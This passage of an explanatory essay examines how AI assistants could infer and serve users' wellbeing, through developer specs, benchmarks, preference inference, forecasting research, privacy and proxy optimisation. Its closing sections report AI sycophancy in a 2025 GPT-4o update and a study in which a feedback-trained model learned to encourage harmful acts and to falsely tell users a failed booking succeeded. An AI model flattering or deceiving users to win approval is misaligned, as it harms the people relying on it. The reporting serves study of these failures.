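Human relationships get much stronger protection. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties to its Model Spec and placed it at the "root" level, the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off. The section also protects the *desire* for human company, which is hard to explain on a simple desire theory. If a user finds the assistant easier company than people, gradually stops wanting friends, and is content, anyone who objects has to either think that friendship is good for people even after they stop wanting it or doubt that the contentment will last. OpenAI doesn't choose between these reasons. It describes root rules as mostly prohibitions on serious harm, so caution may explain this one better than any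 theory of wellbeing does.

Some passages say only that the user should decide, which doesn't reveal a theory of wellbeing because it is compatible with almost any view of what makes a decision good. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is no longer sure about a partner asks whether to break up. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when things started to change, while the rejected one answers yes. A desire theorist would like the approved reply, but so might a list theorist who puts autonomy on the list, or a hedonist who thinks that people usually know best what will make them happy. Similarly, Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

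### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's language is closest to plain desire theory when it describes how it judges whether ChatGPT is succeeding. Its stated aim is to help people thrive in all the ways *they* want. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that the product is useful.

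These measures track different targets. Whether Maya did what she came for depends on her intentions, and whether she returns is a revealed preference. Parfit's addict also comes back every morning. Returning is decent evidence of usefulness for someone who wants help with spreadsheets, and much weaker evidence for someone who is lonely. (Whether a company that sells subscriptions will read the evidence fairly is a separate matter, taken up later.)

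The aim has a deeper problem if assistants help shape what their users want. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to consult assistants when making long-term plans and choosing life goals, and think this could influence who people want to become. If a year of conversations makes Maya more ambitious, the fact that the assistant now gives her what she wants doesn't justify the change.

The same post ends with a test that doesn't rely on what the user wants. The test is whether the staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This is a good test for cruelty or carelessness, but for a choice like Maya's it is circular in the same way as the benevolent adviser in informed desire theory. A father who values security and a friend who values adventure could both love Maya and feel reassured by opposite advice.

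OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's intention to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Distinguishing beneficial from non-beneficial time requires a view of what benefits people. OpenAI is wary of supplying one for society at large. It argues that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own idea of the social good, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. Yet it also accepts that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgements that intelligence alone won't settle. Declining to judge for society may be wise, but the people and programs that grade replies to Maya still have to rate some above others.

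### Tests of flourishing

Designers of a test for whether an assistant supports human flourishing have to specify what counts as flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of a good life, including finance, character and meaning. The questions come from academic papers, professional licensing exams, existing benchmarks for language models, and research on activities that help people flourish. Some questions have a correct answer. Several language models grade the responses to the rest, each in the role of an expert in one of the dimensions.

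The judges also mark an answer on any other dimension they consider relevant, so a reply about money can gain or lose points for character and meaning. If Maya asks whether the raise would cover the higher rent, a reply that does the sum and then mentions her father might score higher than one that only does the sum. This fits objective list theory well, because on that theory her father matters whether or not she brought him up.

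It fits OpenAI's document less well. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, and a reply that opens with the need to justify the venture ethically counts as a violation. A judge playing an expert on character might well score the second reply higher. An assistant can't fully satisfy both standards, and better training won't remove the disagreement because it is about values.

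The benchmark's list of dimensions comes from a flourishing measure developed by Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. It was adapted in collaboration with Barna, a polling firm that studies religion in American life, and Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Most people would consider much of the list part of wellbeing, but a secular psychologist in Copenhagen or a Buddhist teacher in Bangkok might have chosen other dimensions. The choice matters because it determines what an assistant can lose points for.

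*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* defends using models as judges by citing research in which a model agreed with human judgements more often than humans agreed with each other. This is reassuring about consistency but less so about wellbeing, because a judge that matches people's opinions of a reply also repeats their mistakes about what would help. The benchmark grades what an assistant writes, not how it affects the user, so an answer could score well on all seven dimensions and still leave the person who followed it worse off.

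Developers' own tests are narrower. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and reports that its models have broadly improved on them over time. The scenarios are designed to measure agreement with the Model Spec, including whatever it leaves vague. OpenAI is also adding emotional reliance on AI to the standard safety tests for future models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. This addition assumes in advance that one kind of dependence is harmful, much as the rule on real-world ties does.

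Anthropic used an automated classifier to test its guidance conversations for sycophancy. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The problem in the relationship conversations is fairly clear, since Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was at fault after hearing one side. The spirituality figure is harder to interpret. If someone believes that a dream was a message from their late mother, a frank sceptic and a respectful listener will disagree about whether Claude should push back, and the classifier's rating can match only one of their views.

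### Whose good life?

The defaults in ordinary advice raise the same question. OpenAI tells its assistant to assume that a user's goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being" unless the context suggests otherwise. This lets the assistant skip many tedious questions, but what is average depends on the population. Self-actualization is a more natural default for a reader of American self-help books than for someone who thinks of a good life mainly as doing right by their family.

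Suppose Maya's family makes decisions like this move jointly, and her father and older brother expect a say. An assistant that tells her only she can decide is trying to be neutral, but it is siding with her against them. Or suppose an aunt tells her bluntly where her duty lies. Moralizing is disrespectful in Askell and colleagues' account of accumulated wisdom, but in Maya's family it might be how an aunt shows that she cares. Humanity's wisdom includes both attitudes, so someone had to choose which one to write down.

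Both companies want the assistant to adapt to context, which offers some protection against this. If Maya explains how her family makes decisions, a good assistant should change its approach. OpenAI also requires the assistant to be respectful and provide cultural context when a user asks about a less mainstream tradition, as in its example about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. That rule helps when the tradition is the subject of the conversation, but when a user asks about a job offer, the tradition is usually in the background and the user may not think to mention it. Users who don't share the default assumptions therefore have to know that they need to explain themselves to get suitable advice, while other users get it without explaining.

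How much this matters depends on how much ideas of a good life differ. Laukkonen and colleagues cite surveys in several countries that found shared patterns, such as the importance of social connection, but also trade-offs that vary with context. If that is right, an assistant can safely assume almost anywhere that Maya's father and friends matter to her life. The default is most likely to mislead the assistant when it has to weigh them against her career.

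### Have developers disclosed their view?

In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues urged developers to be open about the conception of wellbeing behind their metrics. Anthropic and OpenAI have perhaps done half of this. They have published long documents on how their assistants should behave, which anyone may reuse, and admitted that their models don't always follow them. The documents show that both companies disapprove of flattery and want users to keep up their human relationships.

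Neither company explains how it defines flourishing, or which good should take priority when two conflict. OpenAI mentions both return visits and long-term usefulness but doesn't explain how it would weigh them if they diverged. Anthropic acknowledges that what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it are open questions.

Developers have a reasonable case for staying vague. A company that committed to one theory would be choosing for a huge number of people who disagree about it, and Askell and colleagues argue more generally that rigid rules turn out badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. But a developer could disclose its view without turning it into a rule. It could publish a few hundred hard cases like Maya's with the replies its graders preferred, and outsiders could see whether the graders usually favored the salary or the father. The paired replies in OpenAI's Model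 Spec are a small step toward this. In the break-up example, though, the approved reply leaves the choice to the user, so it shows how OpenAI wants such decisions made but not which life OpenAI thinks would go better.

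## How can an assistant work out what is good for a particular person?

An assistant with a theory of wellbeing still has to apply it to Maya, and it can't look up how her life is going. It has to estimate this from her choices, what she says she wants, her ratings and reports of how she feels, and facts such as her income and how long she sleeps. Her choices are the most plentiful evidence, and there is a standard method for interpreting them.

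### From choices back to values

Economists and machine learning researchers developed this method separately and ended up with nearly the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. It assumes that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to

exp(β × value)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains that they choose at random when β = 0 and get closer to always choosing the best option as β increases. The Bradley-Terry formula for raters is the same rule with two options and β fixed at 1.

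Suppose Maya can spend Thursday evenings either with friends or on paid overtime, and over a year she saw her friends on 39 Thursdays out of 52. The assistant starts with a guess at what each kind of evening is worth to her, calculates how probable that guess makes her actual choices, and adjusts the guess until they are as probable as possible. She chose her friends three times as often as overtime, so the best fit is

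β × (value of friends − value of overtime) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

That is one equation with two unknowns. If β is 1, seeing her friends is worth 1.1 more to her than working overtime, and if β is 0.1, it is worth 11 more. Her choices may reflect a weak preference followed consistently or a strong one followed carelessly. Varying the overtime pay helps. Suppose she sees her friends on 75% of Thursdays when overtime pays £60, but only 50% when it pays £120. An evening with them is then worth about £120 to her whatever β is, because the rule gives even odds only when the two options have equal value.

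Many choices matter mostly for what they lead to. The full method therefore counts both an option's immediate value and the value of the situations it will probably lead to, with later situations discounted. Without this step, an assistant would take Maya's year of evening classes as proof that she loves the classes themselves, even if she took them for what they would lead to.

The method can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and so improved its recommended routes by 16–24%. But choosing a route is an easier case than deciding whether to move to another city. Most drivers know roughly what they want from a route and find out within the hour whether they got it, while people take much longer to learn whether a move was a mistake.

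The randomness in the rule also has two interpretations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the rule by assuming that a person settles for something good enough, which makes the odd choices small errors. Economists usually assume that the person chose correctly, for reasons the observer couldn't see. If Maya works late one Thursday, she may have had a lapse, or her friends may have cancelled. An assistant might reasonably remind her if she had a lapse, but if her friends cancelled, she made no mistake that needs correcting.

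### Values and mistakes can look the same

People's errors often lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many choices as random errors tend to. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who can see only a few steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward instead of a better one further away. A program that assumes the usual choice rule infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

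Adjusting β only partly fixes this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating β from simulated feedback was useful, but that a well-chosen β could not always capture a systematic bias. Standard preference training uses one fixed β for all the human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

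People who are still learning pose a related problem, because their early choices are poor evidence of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can recover such a person's preferences under some assumptions about how they learn, but that under others no method can guarantee it. Maya would be in this position during her first months in a new city.

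Suppose that Maya has chatted with her assistant at 1 a.m. on twenty of the last thirty nights and slept through the other ten. With β at 1, the choice rule puts chatting about 0.7 ahead of sleep. Perhaps she values these conversations that much more because 1 a.m. is her only quiet hour. Or perhaps she would rather sleep, by a margin of 1.3, but having the phone beside her bed adds a pull of 2 towards chatting that has nothing to do with what she values. The net pull is still 0.7, so this account also predicts twenty nights in thirty. Another year of data wouldn't show which account is right, because both give the same probability of chatting on any night.

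Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes every bias. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of values, some planner would produce exactly those actions. Gabriel cites a milder degeneracy problem, in which many goals fit the behaviour of someone who chooses well. Watching that person in enough different situations can narrow down the goals. Without assuming that Maya chooses well, an assistant that could predict her every action in every situation would still not know what she wanted.

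The natural reply is that the assistant should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- Maya values nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She values exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
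- She hates everything she does, and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts of her are short. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account is longer, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. They also prove that even a sensible account has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always acts against her own wishes.

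To work out what is good for Maya, the assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to value and what counts as a mistake. It can't get these from observation alone. One such assumption is that what Maya says at noon about her 1 a.m. chats is better evidence of what is good for her than the chats themselves. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time and often agree, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently.

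A language model has presumably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, so an assistant doesn't start from behaviour alone. It can guess, as a friend would, that someone typing "can't sleep again" would rather be asleep. This makes the result less alarming in practice. But the assistant's view of Maya then depends partly on what people have written about other lives, and no amount of data on her behaviour can show whether those assumptions are right for her.

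### Two selves and one record of time spent

One approach is to state a normative assumption openly and see what follows. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) do this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest what they want or making things worse. They model the person as an impulsive self and a reflective self that share control, and they assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones.

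The model concerns a feed of posts or videos, but it could equally describe a series of replies from an assistant. After each item, the impulsive self takes over with probability p and goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. The expected results of a visit are:

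- **Value to the user:** (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- **Items consumed:** 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The last term in each line is the time after the reflective self has had enough. This time lengthens the session and reduces the value. For example, let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so Maya wants five items on average.

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Items wanted | Items consumed | Value to Maya |
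|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off by 9, so her reflective self stops visiting. A company that tracked only how long she stayed would see that time rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why a platform's heaviest users sometimes suddenly delete their accounts.

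A longer session can also be good for the user. If better replies made Maya want nine items, and impulse played no part, she would consume nine and get a value of 18. In the table, a session of the same length is worth only 6 to her.

Time spent can be a misleading measure of value even when the user isn't acting on impulse. Suppose Maya asks whether the rent in the new city would use up her raise. One assistant answers in 5 minutes and gives her 10 units of value. Another takes 25 minutes, with a tour of the neighbourhoods and several follow-up questions, and gives her 4. The slower assistant scores five times as high on time spent, but it gives Maya less than half the value, or 0.16 units per minute against 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is worse for the user than some alternative, then either it triggers impulse more often, or it holds the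 user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. They compare the second case to a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

This can happen even though the company in the model wants only what is good for its users, because it can observe only their behaviour. A further problem arises when a company trains a system to increase a measure of that behaviour.

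Kleinberg and colleagues suggest supplementing the log with surveys. If Maya says she wanted about five items and the log shows nine, the four extra items imply that p is around 80%. A company could also check how reported satisfaction varies with session length. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming.

Users can try to correct the system themselves by changing how they use it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a psychologist chatbot that someone uses for weeks. The system picks the default mode, the person's reflective self chooses whether to start a session in a given mode, and their impulsive self determines how long the session lasts. If the default mode holds them longest but helps them less than another would, they have to use it less often to get the system to change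 the default. Until it does, they lose any help the skipped sessions would have given.

The reflective self is plausibly right about eating crisps, but it is less plausible that it is always right. Some people plan to spend every evening on self-improvement and are much happier on the evenings when the plan fails. A hedonist would say the impulsive self is right in those cases.

### How well people predict their own feelings

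Asking Maya what she wants avoids many of these problems. But her answer will depend on how she expects to feel in each city, and people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, which *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) calls the impact bias. One cause is that they focus on the event and forget what else will be going on. Maya pictures the empty Saturdays and leaves out the new colleagues and the nearby park. People also recover faster once they make sense of what happened, and they don't foresee how quickly they will do so.

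The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* lists other biases, including the region-beta paradox, in which intense feelings fade faster than mild ones. Maya's grief at leaving might be gone by spring, while her mild annoyance at the commute lasts for years.

Researchers disagree about how large the impact bias is. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, the psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues attribute much of it to how researchers ask their questions. In their view, people accurately predict how they will feel about an event, but the studies make them seem to overestimate how they will feel in general. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the standard conclusion too simple, because some studies find that people predict their feelings accurately or underestimate them.

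People can usually predict whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, as *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* notes. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, participants predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately than their frequency or duration. Medical students who predicted intensity well were more satisfied with their hospital placements several months later. So the assistant should believe Maya if she says that leaving will hurt, but it has less reason to trust her if she says that it will hurt for years.

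Her answer may also change from one month to the next. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short life stories that differed in income, length of life, work and relationships, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. By the study's estimate, people answered as if at random about 30% of the time. These were strangers' lives, and Maya has thought much harder about her own. Still, one answer from one evening is weak evidence for planning her year, and the assistant could ask her again a few weeks later.

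### Ratings, moods and measurements

Maya's ratings of the assistant's replies show little more than whether she liked reading them. Reports of how she feels are more relevant to her wellbeing. If she recorded her mood on her phone several times a day, the entries would show how her Saturdays with her father actually feel, without relying on prediction or much on memory. This is nearly the best evidence a hedonist could want, but it leaves out whatever else she values about those afternoons. She can take those other things into account when asked how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, though her answer may depend more on her standards than on how her days go.

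Numerical reports also depend on how people use the scale. Two people who feel the same may answer 7 and 9 because one of them avoids scores near the top. Psychologists therefore check whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups before comparing their scores. PLOS's *Life satisfaction around the world* describes such a check on a widely used questionnaire across 65 nations and 40 languages. An assistant with a single user can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing Maya's scores only with her own earlier ones. But her use of the scale can change too. After a month of visiting her father in hospital, she may rate an ordinary week 8 when she used to rate it 6.

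Bank balances and sleep trackers don't have this problem, but they leave out context. A tracker can show that Maya slept for five hours, but not whether she was up worrying, dancing or looking after her father. Her bank balance doesn't show what the money is for.

Even perfect measurements of a person's wellbeing wouldn't establish what causes it to change. Suppose Maya's mood is lower on days after she chats with the assistant at 1 a.m. The chats may be making her sleep less, or bad days may be keeping her awake and leading her to chat, in which case the chats might even be helping. To test this, the assistant could suggest that she flip a coin each evening for a month to decide whether her phone stays in the kitchen overnight, then compare her mood on the mornings after each result. One person's month is a small sample, but the coin prevents bad days from determining which nights she keeps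 the phone with her. She couldn't run this kind of experiment on a decision like moving to another city.

Statistical adjustment is of limited help because it can hide the benefit an assistant is trying to estimate. In international surveys, people with more education are only slightly more satisfied than others, if at all, once researchers account for income, marriage and occupation. If Maya's weekend course works by raising her income, as she hopes, then adjusting for income removes that benefit from the estimate. An assistant relying on the adjusted results might wrongly conclude that the course won't do her much good.

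### How accurately can a language model guess?

A model trained on millions of accounts of human lives might be able to skip some of this and guess how a person is doing. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this so far. It used survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries, gave four models facts such as each person's income, health, education and country, and had them predict the person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale.

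The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, and a simple statistical regression by 1.37. The gap is larger than it looks, since a major event such as unemployment or marriage has an effect of only about 0.4 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers had fitted the regression to other people's answers to the same question, while the models had to rely mostly on their training. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also fairly small and far weaker than today's.

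The direction of the errors is more informative than their size.

| What the models had to judge | How they went wrong |
|---|---|
| People with very low satisfaction | Largest errors of all |
| Income and a sense of freedom | Gave them too little weight |
| Education | Three of the four models gave it too much weight |
| Unemployment and poor health | Predicted too large a drop |
| Differences between countries | Made them far too small |

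A guess about someone who rates their life 2 out of 10 can be far off only by being too high, so the large errors for unhappy people must mostly be overestimates. Mistakes matter most for these people. An assistant with the same biases might also overrate education and tell Maya to take the weekend course, and miss how much she would hate a job where she had no control.

After adjusting for personal circumstances, the survey's country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, even though the researchers had told them where each person lived. The models underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. They also gave money about the same weight everywhere, although in the data it matters more in poorer countries. Some of the differences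 in the survey may come from how people in each country use the scale, but an assistant that has to predict their answers needs to account for that too.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on how alike phrases sound. To test this, they gave the models invented research that linked life satisfaction to things such as listening to unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. They then asked about intermediate phrases that the research had not mentioned. For three of the four models, predictions changed smoothly with the wording. *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, the version of the study published in PNAS, reports that giving models real findings about poorly represented countries reduced the errors but did not remove them.

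Hearing from the person directly might help more than a list of facts about them. In *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about a typical day in the Covid lockdown. The models estimated each person's scores on the Ryff scale, a questionnaire that resembles an objective list because it covers autonomy, purpose, relationships and three other areas. The best reliable correlation with people's actual scores was about 0.44, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation. The paper's headline correlation of 0.8 excludes the fifth to a quarter of speakers whose scores the models got most wrong, and identifying those speakers requires already knowing their actual scores.

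Here the models underestimated how well the speakers were doing. The speakers' average score was 92 out of 126, and the models' averages ranged from 54 to 86. A minute of talk about lockdown is bound to sound bleak, and Maya's assistant could make the same mistake if she mostly talks to it when something is wrong.

Newer models do better at a related task, predicting what people want. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories that they gave human participants. The model's choice matched a given person's about 66–68% of the time, while two participants' choices matched 61% of the time. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the life most people truly preferred in 86–92% of pairs.

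This is impressive, but it concerns the typical American. In an average pair, about 20% of people truly preferred the other life. The model's predictions did not meaningfully improve when the researchers gave the model a participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and even their answers to eight questions about money, work, risk and similar matters. An assistant like this would have a good idea of what most people would choose in Maya's place, but to tell whether she is an exception, it would need to know a lot more about her than a short questionnaire can reveal.

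### What better inference costs in privacy

The most useful details about a person are often the most private. To learn why Maya is awake at 1 a.m., an assistant might need to know about her health, her father's diagnosis and her debts. It may also learn things she never meant to tell it. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from what people wrote. It argues that counting only what users openly disclose therefore understates the privacy risk.

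*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes what a system remembers, such as "visits her father on Saturdays", from what it infers, such as "feels guilty about her father". People may object to an inference even when they accept the memory, so the paper proposes showing users each inference together with the messages behind it. Maya could then correct a wrong one, which would also make the assistant more accurate.

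Assistants have tended to collect such facts without being asked. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of 7,051 entries in ChatGPT's saved memory, more than 95% were saved without the user asking it to remember anything, although OpenAI told users on its help pages that they controlled what it remembered. About 41% of the entries contained health information. Most of this was mild, such as an age or occupation mentioned alongside a health question, and a classifier rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. Some users may have known that the feature worked this way and left it on. The data end in February 2026 and cover an older version of ChatGPT's memory.

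Zaman and Hoque also found that the system sometimes recorded passing complaints as lasting traits, such as by calling a cough "persistent". This is a privacy problem, and it also makes the assistant worse at judging what is good for someone. If Maya says in February that she is lonely and the assistant stores this as a fact about her, it may still treat her as lonely in June, even if she no longer is.

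Stored facts can also turn up where the user doesn't expect them. In one example from *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026), an assistant looks up someone's medical information to recommend a restaurant that suits their allergies. In another, a health detail someone shared with an assistant later influences a shopping service's recommendations. Even an explanation of a recommendation can reveal part of the user's history to anyone who can see the screen.

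An assistant's memory may then lead people to reveal even more. Psychologists have long known that when one person discloses something, it encourages the other to do the same, and *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes such a self-reinforcing loop in AI agents with lasting memory.

Maya can at least weigh this drawback against better advice, and she can decline to answer if the assistant asks her directly why she is awake. Her father doesn't have these choices. The assistant needs to know how ill he is to judge whether she should move, and he may not know that she has told it about his illness.

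## What goes wrong when an assistant pursues a false measure of wellbeing?

However much Maya's assistant learns about her, it has to work towards something it can score. Any score, such as her mood entries or her ratings of its replies, leaves out part of her wellbeing. An incomplete measure can still be a decent guide, as a thermometer is to an illness, but problems start when a capable system tries to maximize it.

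### The good that nobody counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and a machine whose score covers only some of them. The person benefits from more of each thing, but each uses up scarce resources such as time or money. The machine keeps changing the world in ways that raise its score. The paper's first theorem is that if the world eventually settles into one state, everything missing from the score will be at its lowest possible level.

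The proof is short. If the machine stopped while the person still had some of a good that its score doesn't count, it could raise the score by taking away a little of that good and putting the freed time or money into something the score does count. So it had not yet maximized its score. This holds even if the machine is neither malicious nor confused.

Take ten free hours of Maya's week, which she can divide between friendship and things that lift her mood, such as swimming. Her true wellbeing is

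√(hours on mood) + √(hours on friendship)

The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first hour with friends adds 1 and the fourth adds about 0.27. The assistant's score includes only the first term.

| Hours on mood | Hours on friendship | Assistant's score | True wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
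| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Maya's wellbeing and the score rise together until the hours are even, so anyone who checked on the assistant early would conclude that it worked. After that, the score keeps rising while her wellbeing falls, slowly at first. The last step is by far the worst: it raises the score by 0.16 and lowers her wellbeing by 0.84.

Maya's loss stops there, since she can't spend fewer than zero hours with her friends. Other goods can fall much further. For example, someone whose assistant ignores money can go deep into debt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers these cases under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, which diminishing returns ensure under some technical assumptions. Second, at least one good omitted from the score must be able to fall far enough.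 The machine will then eventually take the person below any given level of wellbeing. This holds for every incomplete score and every method of raising it.

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety, and the community's wellbeing, but can include only two of these in the score the system maximizes. Whichever two they choose, the total value of all four ends up lower than it started.

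One remedy is to forbid the assistant to change anything its score doesn't measure. If Maya currently spends two hours on her mood, five with friends and three on nothing in particular, the assistant can fill only the last three. That raises her wellbeing from 3.65 to 4.47 without taking time from her friends. But the rule requires a list of everything the assistant must leave alone, and anyone who could write that list could have included those things in the score.

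The other remedy is to revise the score regularly. When Maya spends one hour on her mood and nine with friends, another hour on her mood is the better use of her time, so counting only mood is fine as long as someone revises the score before she spends more than five hours on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement, provided that the machine wastes nothing, changes things slowly compared with how often people check, and never stops them from correcting it or switching it off. These conditions are realistic for a weekly timetable but less so for a move to another city, which happens in one step and is hard to reverse.

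Later theoretical work has shifted its focus from goods that the measure leaves out to imprecise training. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) works out how accurate a training method must be, given what people value, to avoid producing a system with catastrophic aims.

### An update that users liked

An assistant doesn't control Maya's hours, and she can ignore its advice, so the theorems are a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its size. The best evidence on the size of the problem concerns approval, which developers can collect cheaply from millions of people. Approval doesn't measure whether a reply was right. An assistant that pursues it tends towards sycophancy, which means giving agreement, praise or validation that the facts don't justify because the user will like it.

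The best-known example is an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

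OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the signals' weights can be enough to favor flattery. In an invented example, a frank reply to Maya scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though nobody decided to reward flattery and the frank reply still scores higher on the primary signal.

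In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

How the update got through review is more worrying. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, though none of them measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied largely on users' approval, the same measure that had gone wrong. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the test and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each launch and let concerns like the testers' stop a release.

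This is a company's early account of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the mistake.

### Training on thumbs alone

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had isolated that signal a year earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they retrained the model on the results and ran another round.

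Within a few rounds the model learned to do harm, and the kind of harm depended on what the simulated users rewarded. Some users confided an urge to use drugs, steal or hurt someone, and liked being encouraged, so the model learned to encourage them. Others wanted a ticket, but the booking tool always failed, and they reacted badly when told. They couldn't see the tool's output, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. With users who were wondering whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

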